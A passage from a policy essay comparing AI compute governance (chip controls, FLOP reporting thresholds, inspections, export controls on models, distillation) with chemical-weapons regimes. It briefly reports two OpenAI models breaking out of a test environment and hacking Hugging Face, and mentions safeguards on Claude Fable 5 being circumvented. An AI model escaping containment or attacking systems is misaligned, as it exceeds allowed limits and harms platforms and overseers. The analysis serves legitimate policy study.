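Supporters can argue that chip controls are very valuable even if some chips are smuggled past them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Iraq's buyers also reported shortages, and Liang had less reason than they did to exaggerate. By Tavenner's comparison, the 450,000 smuggled chips have only as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Chinese companies would presumably have built many more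 such supercomputers if they could have bought chips freely. The controls also don't need to last forever, because a delay of a few years could matter while AI is improving quickly.

Critics reply that the delay has a drawback that grows over time. Every sale that Nvidia loses gives Huawei a customer, money to improve its chips and programmers who learn to use them. Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. The rules also treat a Chinese hospital and a Chinese arms laboratory alike, whereas the chemical treaty lets its members trade most chemicals for lawful purposes. Huawei's growing output supports the critics' argument, but China's government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls explain only part of that growth.

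On the evidence so far, supporters have the better case about total computing power, but critics are right that the controls do little against specific military projects. The critics' case will get stronger if Huawei meets its production plans, because the United States would then be giving up sales without creating much of a shortage. An early sign would be Chinese buyers no longer paying a large premium for smuggled chips, which would probably mean the chips are no longer scarce.

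## Reporting of large training runs and data centres

A government that licenses a sale of AI chips learns little from the licence about how a data centre uses them years later. The data centre's owner and customers know, and a law can require them to report it. These duties resemble the chemical industry's declarations, except that AI developers report training compute in FLOP (arithmetic operations) instead of tonnes of chemicals.

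Only a small number of companies train the largest AI models, whereas thousands of chemical plants file returns, so AI should be easier to supervise in that respect. Its reporting thresholds are harder to keep current, because the computing needed for a given capability falls every year and a threshold in FLOP goes out of date with it. A threshold in tonnes of precursor stays useful for decades, since chemistry fixes how much precursor goes into a tonne of nerve agent.

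### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually learn early because training takes considerable planning and they allocate computing power in advance, as the Act's preamble points out (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*).

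Suppose a company reserves 6,000 chips for 100 days, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It will pass the threshold around day 48, but its plan already shows this, so the two-week notice period probably starts before training begins. The company can send arguments against the classification with its notice. If the classification stands, the company must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

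These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models, obtaining access to them and ordering corrections (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

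California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, doesn't require developers to tell the state when a training run passes its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Developers that cross the threshold must, among other duties, publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's legislature amended the state's RAISE Act to resemble the Californian law, but the act has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

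President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 briefly created a broader federal scheme. It required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, whatever their owners used them for. BIS proposed a rule in 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never took effect, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

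| Regime | Trigger | Main report | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notice within two weeks | European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
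| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Incidents within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a cluster of 10²⁰ operations a second | Training runs and clusters | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |

Two federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated to lawmakers, would override three state laws: SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk.

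None of these schemes includes a reliable way to check the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that no authority had an independent technical means of verifying a compute figure or establishing that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Ansari still considers the revoked order a useful precedent because it showed that reporting is administratively possible. That assessment is generous, since the order lasted less than 15 months and never dealt with a developer who wanted to cheat.

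### The threshold problem in numbers

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that better algorithms improve training efficiency about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in three years (10²⁶ ÷ 6³).

A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an H100, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) if it averages 40% of that speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. Three years later, reaching the same capability in the same time needs about 135.

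If a chip rents for $2 an hour, which is a guess, the cost falls from about $139 million to $650,000. The 135 chips would also be far below the roughly 760 H200s at which the new American rule on rented chips applies. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the H100's arithmetic speed, so about 60 of them would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the sixfold rate, which may well be too high for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, one change to a model's design saves about 10% of the computing at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A rate measured on large models would then overstate what a group with 135 chips can gain.

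Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress by training small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They combined each year's public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public data. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

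That figure is probably too low for a leading laboratory because it leaves out private methods and everything developers do after the first stage of training. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters for a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Chips for a 100-day run | Time until it needs less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
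| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Never |
| 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 3 years 8 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 135 | 1 year 3 months |

All three growth rates assume that progress is steady and that the developer knows the best methods. A small group may not know them, because laboratories keep many of their methods secret. Even so, at the slowest rate, the compute needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold in under four years, which is a short time for a law.

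Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more new models, while the capability that first worried legislators becomes achievable with less compute than the threshold. This is why experts give opposite advice. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, would raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that it covers only the most advanced models, while Anthropic wants American legislators to lower theirs to 10²⁵ FLOP.

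### Claude models below the American threshold

Anthropic's reason became clearer on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting all stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. Outsiders had generally guessed higher, and laboratories normally keep such numbers from their competitors, so regulators could not know how many leading models their threshold missed until a company chose to reveal its figures.

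According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had supported the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 53 as a starting point and had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation.

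The European rules have a lower threshold but did not work much better in that case. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. Officials who have been notified that a model exists do not necessarily find out what it does later.

Anthropic's disclosure also worries people who hope for an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which countries would publish their algorithms while monitors watched every cluster large enough to misuse them. If leading models need less computing than the plan's designers thought, clusters too small to be monitored will become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities take, and guessed that Anthropic's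 strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, monitors would still catch the training runs that matter most today, but not for long at the sixfold rate.

### Inspections modelled on the chemical treaty

Several researchers have proposed an inspectorate for AI, some modelled on the OPCW and others on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that developers used their declared computing as they claimed, and that nobody was running a large amount of undeclared computing. The table lists the main components.

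| Component | What it would detect | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Large sites whose owner, size or power use does not match the return | Electricity meters, cloud companies' billing records | A duty to declare, and a way to find hidden sites |
| Chip register | Chips that have left their declared owner or place | Makers' sales records, serial numbers | A shared register, and data on chips already sold or smuggled |
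| Training logs | Runs that a developer left out or understated | Developers' own logs, performance counters on some chips | Proof that a log is complete and genuine |
| Challenge inspections | Secret sites and false declarations | Satellite images, intelligence, whistleblowers | A treaty that gives inspectors the right to enter |

Cloud companies that run declared data centres already record which chips a customer used, for how long and with how much power, because they need this for billing. Ansari rates such records as ready for use. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, and was right 95% of the time in tests covering ten kinds of model.

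Even with that accuracy, most alarms can be false when training runs are rare. Suppose that a cloud company handles 10,000 large jobs, that 100 of them are AI training, and that the software misclassifies 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. Inspectors could deal with the false alarms by asking the flagged customers for an explanation. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their training runs.

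A chip register would record the owner and location of each advanced chip from the factory onwards. Measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message could help confirm where it is. The register would show if 500 chips were missing, but not what the remaining chips were being used for. It would also be incomplete from the start, because smugglers may already have taken several hundred thousand chips into China.

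Baker and colleagues describe a method for computing that is equivalent to the mass balance used by chemical inspectors. Inspectors would use power meters and other evidence to estimate how much work a data centre could have done, then compare that with the work its owner declared. They would check that a declared training run was genuine by repeating parts of it on computers that both sides trusted.

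Suppose a site with 10,000 chips declares jobs that add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days. If the chips ran at 40% of top speed, they could have done about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so enough computing is unaccounted for to have trained another model at the EU's threshold. If they ran at 30%, they could have done only 2.6 × 10²⁵, and almost nothing is unaccounted for. Unlike a chemical inspector, who can weigh a drum, an AI inspector has to estimate efficiency, and a modest error can hide a training run or suggest one that never happened. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the problems that need more research.

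A tamper-proof meter inside each chip would make the estimate unnecessary. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Leading chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built meters, which might then take another four years to spread widely enough.

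That adds up to at least five and a half years. At the slow rate of 1.9-fold a year, a run that now needs 29,000 chips would by then need about 900. At sixfold a year it would need two, which mainly shows that the sixfold rate should not be projected so far ahead.

Challenge inspections would matter most for hidden sites, which no return or log can reveal. Infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data centre, and staff can report one. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work the components closest to ready, because they need no new technology. In August 2026, the Commission opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. It took defectors to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, so reports from insiders deserve more attention relative to chip meters.

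Inspectors visiting at short notice would probably find less evidence in a data centre than in a chemical plant. Traces of a nerve agent can survive in pipes and drains for years, but an owner can delete a model and its logs within minutes. Inspectors would need records stored where the owner could not alter them.

Inspectors would also need to be independent of the companies they inspect. Of the two American bills, the FRONTIER Act would set standards and licences for outside evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, wrote on X that under self-certification auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits". The objection is sound, and the OPCW avoids the problem by sending its own inspectors.

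### Large sites, small sites and secrets

Declarations are best suited to the largest AI training runs and data centres. A run on 29,000 H100s draws well over 29 megawatts for more than three months, which the electricity company will notice. Few organisations can build such a site, and those that do have lawyers, investors and thousands of staff, any of whom may object to a false declaration. Reporting also takes little extra work, because a developer planning a $139 million training run already knows how many chips it has reserved.

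These advantages disappear at a small scale. The 135 chips in the worked example would draw perhaps 150 kilowatts. BLOOM, an openly published language model, averaged about the same during training, at 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A power company would not find that load unusual. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to sites that use thousands of chips for months, partly to leave smaller users alone, so a regime built to their design would miss this run even if every part of it worked.

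A developer can also spread one training run over several companies' data centres. Each cloud company then sees only its own share, and software that recognises training becomes less accurate. Ansari reports a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold. This would catch a careless customer, but one who used five companies under five names would stay below the threshold at each and go unnoticed unless the companies compared records.

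Some capability gains come after pretraining, the stage people usually measure, in which a model learns to predict text. In figures published by Kaplan, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an internal Anthropic capability index, because Anthropic had improved reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. SB 53 counts the computing used in that later stage, so a developer cannot escape the law by moving work there.

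Training thresholds do not count the computing that a finished model uses on each task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving as users give them more time on a problem, even well beyond the amounts they used in training. A model that seemed harmless when users used little computing on each task may therefore become more dangerous when they use more, without further training, and nobody would have to file a new notice.

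Secrecy is a serious difficulty, though perhaps a smaller one than it first appears. In October 2026 Anthropic let the research organisation METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

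METR saw the evidence, although the public did not, so the comparison with the chemical treaty is less unfavourable than it looks. Under that treaty, a plant that hides too much risks a finding of uncertainty, but OPCW inspectors also keep trade secrets confidential. The episode therefore suggests that a developer will admit an inspector it trusts. It is much weaker evidence about whether an American developer would admit an inspector from China, which an international regime would require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a promise to host evaluators from several organisations and gives figures on how the company divides its computing. These steps are voluntary, and the company can end them.

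The most fundamental difference between controls on AI and on chemical weapons is that AI has no agreed ban to verify. A state caught with an undeclared nerve agent has violated a treaty, but no treaty forbids a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Researchers have proposed several agreements, including a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and another that would set legal caps on computing, but Ansari places all of them at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

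Supporters can answer that declarations are useful before a ban exists, because governments would learn how fast the largest runs are growing and whom to call after an incident. This argument is convincing for national laws, which can make a false declaration an offence whatever the model does. It is weaker between states, because a government that has promised nothing about AI has little reason to open its data centres to a rival.

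### Capability and company size as thresholds

If compute is a poor guide to danger, a law could instead refer to what a model can do. The AI Act already allows this in part. According to the European Commission's guidance, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk based on capability tests, the number of users, how easily the model scales or the tools it can reach. Such a designation resembles the is-informed letters used in export control, because it binds one developer and officials must already know about the model.

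Capability is closer than computing power to what governments worry about, but nobody can measure it before the model exists. A developer can count its chips in advance, and a law based on test results gives officials no warning. Tests can also understate the ability of a model that improves with more computing per task, because an evaluator with a small budget may record a lower ability than a user who can spend more will get.

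A single measure of capability is also easy to get around. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves by common limits based on how well their models predict text, along with other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that a developer held to such a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's abilities without changing its text-prediction score and may bring safety problems of its own. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with evidence on whether it can escape monitoring and how much of the developer's research AI performs.

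One advantage of using company size is that accountants already measure it. The $500 million revenue test in SB 53 spares university groups and most start-ups from the heavier duties. It would also answer much of investor David Sacks's objection to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, which he expects to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). His concern is reasonable, because at $2 a chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford today.

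But revenue doesn't measure danger. A revenue test would miss a secretive laboratory with rich backers and no customers, as well as a state's own weapons programme. It is probably best to use a developer's size and compute together to decide who must file a return, since both are known early, and to use test results to decide who gets an inspection. The law would need to set a date for reviewing the filing threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the threshold will be six times too high after one year, and 36 times too high if the legislature takes two years to amend it.

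## Published algorithms and AI models offered online

A developer that keeps an AI model on its own servers can refuse a customer, change what the model will do, or switch it off. Nobody has that control over a method published in a journal or a model whose weights anyone can download, because everyone who reads the method or downloads the weights has a complete copy. This problem first arose in US export law with encryption, the mathematics of scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key can read them.

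### Encryption in the 1990s

Until late 1996 the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a State Department licence, and officials treated posting it online as sending it abroad. Companies could get quick approval for products with short, 40-bit keys, so Netscape offered its web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to find one by having idle computers try the possibilities.

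Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption method he had invented. Officials classed his source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a munition. Bernstein sued, arguing that source code is speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, ruling two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. But the court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the hearing.

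Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department, which had by then taken over the export controls, told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the same code in electronic form. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

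The legal distinction between exporting code on paper and exporting it on disk was hard to defend. In 1997, volunteers in Europe rebuilt PGP, an email encryption program, by scanning thousands of pages of its printed code. The books containing the code had left the United States legally. Foreign companies were also making their own encryption products, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 from 35 countries.

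New US rules in January 2000 let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. The rules also let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a single technical review. Since 2021, people posting public source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard methods.

Companies that wanted foreign customers generally obeyed the encryption controls, so for several years ordinary people abroad got weaker products. But the controls had almost no effect on anyone willing to type in or scan a published method. The weaker export-grade encryption was still a security risk in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it on the many websites that still supported it.

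### Why published knowledge has no seller

The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to published information and software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exclusion to the free-speech values of the First Amendment. Under section 734.7, something is published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. An American who emails a published paper to a foreign weapons laboratory therefore needs no export licence for the paper, although helping the laboratory use it may break the separate rule on supporting weapons programmes.

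Even without the exclusion, a control list would do little to contain a published algorithm. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If BIS had listed it a year later, an engineer in Shanghai could still have written the program from a copy of the paper, and customs officers would have had no shipment to stop.

A catch-all clause works no better, because it depends on the exporter knowing something about the buyer, and someone who publishes a paper seldom knows who reads it. BIS could send that person an is-informed letter, but thousands of other people would already have copies and no reason to obey. Chemicals are easier to control because buyers use them up and have to reorder, which gives officials another chance to intervene.

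Before publication, methods can still be reviewed or kept secret. In the early 1980s, American cryptographers could submit papers to the National Security Agency for voluntary review, but this arrangement did not bind researchers in other countries. AI companies now keep many of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, which probably limits the spread of those methods more than export law could. The secrecy lasts only until an employee leaves with the idea or someone else discovers it.

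### The 2025 control on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control the part of an AI model that its maker can keep secret. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for licensing chips worldwide, also required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm, summarised the main terms:

- The control covered closed-weight models, whose makers do not publish the weights, if training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
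- It also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.
- Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send weights to most destinations without a licence, though not to arms-embargoed countries such as China.
- Open-weight models were exempt, however much computing they had used.
- Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt.

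Exempting open weights followed the usual treatment of published information. The exemption for weaker closed models was more unusual but rather sensible, because requiring a licence achieves little if the buyer can download a better model. But it meant that a foreign company could reduce the number of models the American control covered by publishing a stronger one. The fixed computing threshold would have reduced coverage further as developers learned to train strong models with fewer operations.

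Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes Commerce's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". BIS never enforced the weights control, so nobody knows whether it would have kept weights out of China. The control would mainly have affected how companies stored weights and protected them from theft, because a company that sells access to a model has no commercial reason to send the weights to a customer.

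### Open weights and the law today

Publishing an AI model's weights requires no US export licence. The strongest open-weight models now come from China and are a few months behind the best American models. American companies depend on them. Nearly 200 US start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The ministry is an interested party, but *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models.

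American export controls cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing an AI model online. The US government could sanction the company or forbid Americans to use its models, but existing copies would keep working. The developer could not recall those copies if someone found a dangerous use for the model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

The government could still try to stop an American developer from releasing weights, which would revive the question the courts left open in the encryption cases. The Junger ruling would help the developer less than it would help someone publishing source code, because a programmer can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can do that with billions of numbers. A court might therefore see a weights file as closer to a machine than a book.

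### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix software flaws. Soon afterwards the government learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

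At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction had no end date and also covered foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices. Lawful permanent residents of the United States did not count as foreign.

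The order did not restrict American customers, but they lost access too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address may suggest where a customer is, but it does not show whether someone in Chicago is Canadian or American. The government had allowed 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening.

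#### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal authorities cited in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

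Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that ground against every foreign person in the world. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

One practical argument for such a broad order is that online accounts are easy to open through a third country, so a ban limited to China and Russia would have encouraged people to use intermediaries, as Iraq used brokers. That might justify strict identity checks in many countries, but it is a poor reason to bar Anthropic's own Canadian or British engineers, whom the company could identify and might have needed to repair the fault.

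Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for an is-informed letter.

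#### Two accounts of the danger

An administration official told Axios that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter after that failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps for a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Rozenshtein (2026) reports this account alongside the company's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

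Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the weakness as narrow and said officials had given only verbal evidence of it. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners very little they could not get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's view that the threat was overstated, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

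Anthropic had a large financial interest in that conclusion, and its tests covered only the weakness in Amazon's report. Officials may also have worried that someone would find a more serious weakness, since Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Kessler testified that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an evaluation that would explain the difference.

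#### From partial exemption to withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 100 American institutions, some of them government agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

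Mythos 5 was released first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, probably because of who could use each model. Anthropic and the government knew who the approved organisations were, whereas anyone could open a Fable 5 account.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments in the withdrawal letter: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

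Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company promised designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

The letter was very effective at forcing a company to negotiate. In 18 days the government got a specific fix and wider access to future models, and no chemical export licence has produced as much so quickly. But the government achieved this by cutting off every customer, including people who used the models to defend computer systems. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to block the technique within a week, and it is hard to see how the worldwide ban improved security beyond that.

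The process also worried some who accept that governments should be able to stop dangerous releases, including Anthropic, which asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal framework plausible on its face but thinks Congress should set standards if Washington intends to switch models on and off. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass emphasized the speed of the resolution, which he said had protected American leadership in AI and security. Speed is an advantage of is-informed letters, but here the company and the government negotiated under a threat that no court had reviewed.

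### Whether online access is an export

Legion LegalTech, a litigation-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded Commerce's powers. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. As in Bernstein's case, the government changed its position before judges could settle the law.

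The dispute is about what a customer receives. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (a "release") counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer who handles the weights probably receives the technology, while a customer receives answers to questions and never sees the weights or source code.

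Harvard Law Review argues that giving customers online access to an AI model is probably not a "release" of the model under export rules. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that a technology is not revealed merely because someone could access it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the fact that customers could learn something about a model from its answers would not make every answer an export of the model.

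BIS's own earlier opinions suggest that it lacks power over remote access. Mayer Brown cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress would also have little need for the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had that power.

In the government's favor, Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers could count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use something already controlled, such as a tool for cyberattacks. That theory targets the danger much better than one based on access. But it would justify controlling only those answers,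 which Anthropic's filters already try to block, whereas the letter controlled the models as a whole.

Harvard Law Review also mentions the exclusion for published information as a possible defence for Anthropic. The defence seems weak, because the public could use Fable 5 but nobody outside the company could copy it. Mythos 5 was not available to the public.

Under current law, Legion had the better argument about ordinary customers, and Commerce had the better argument about staff who handle model weights. BIS seems to have taken a safer route with its November 2026 rule on rented chips, which does not treat a customer's log-in as an export. The unsettled law may have little practical effect, because a company that loses revenue every day will probably negotiate before it sues. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not join the voluntary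 review of new models set up by an executive order on 2 June.

### Distillation as copying through lawful access

A customer who cannot see a strong model's weights can still copy some of what the model does through distillation. The customer sends the model a large number of questions and trains their own model to give similar answers. Because the second model learns from examples of good work, this usually takes much less computing than discovering the same skills from scratch.

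Developers routinely distil their own large models, which means training cheaper models on the large models' answers. The practice is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competitors. A distiller's purchases also look ordinary. If a company collected a million answers of 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost $50,000. Spread over 500 accounts, that would be $100 per account.

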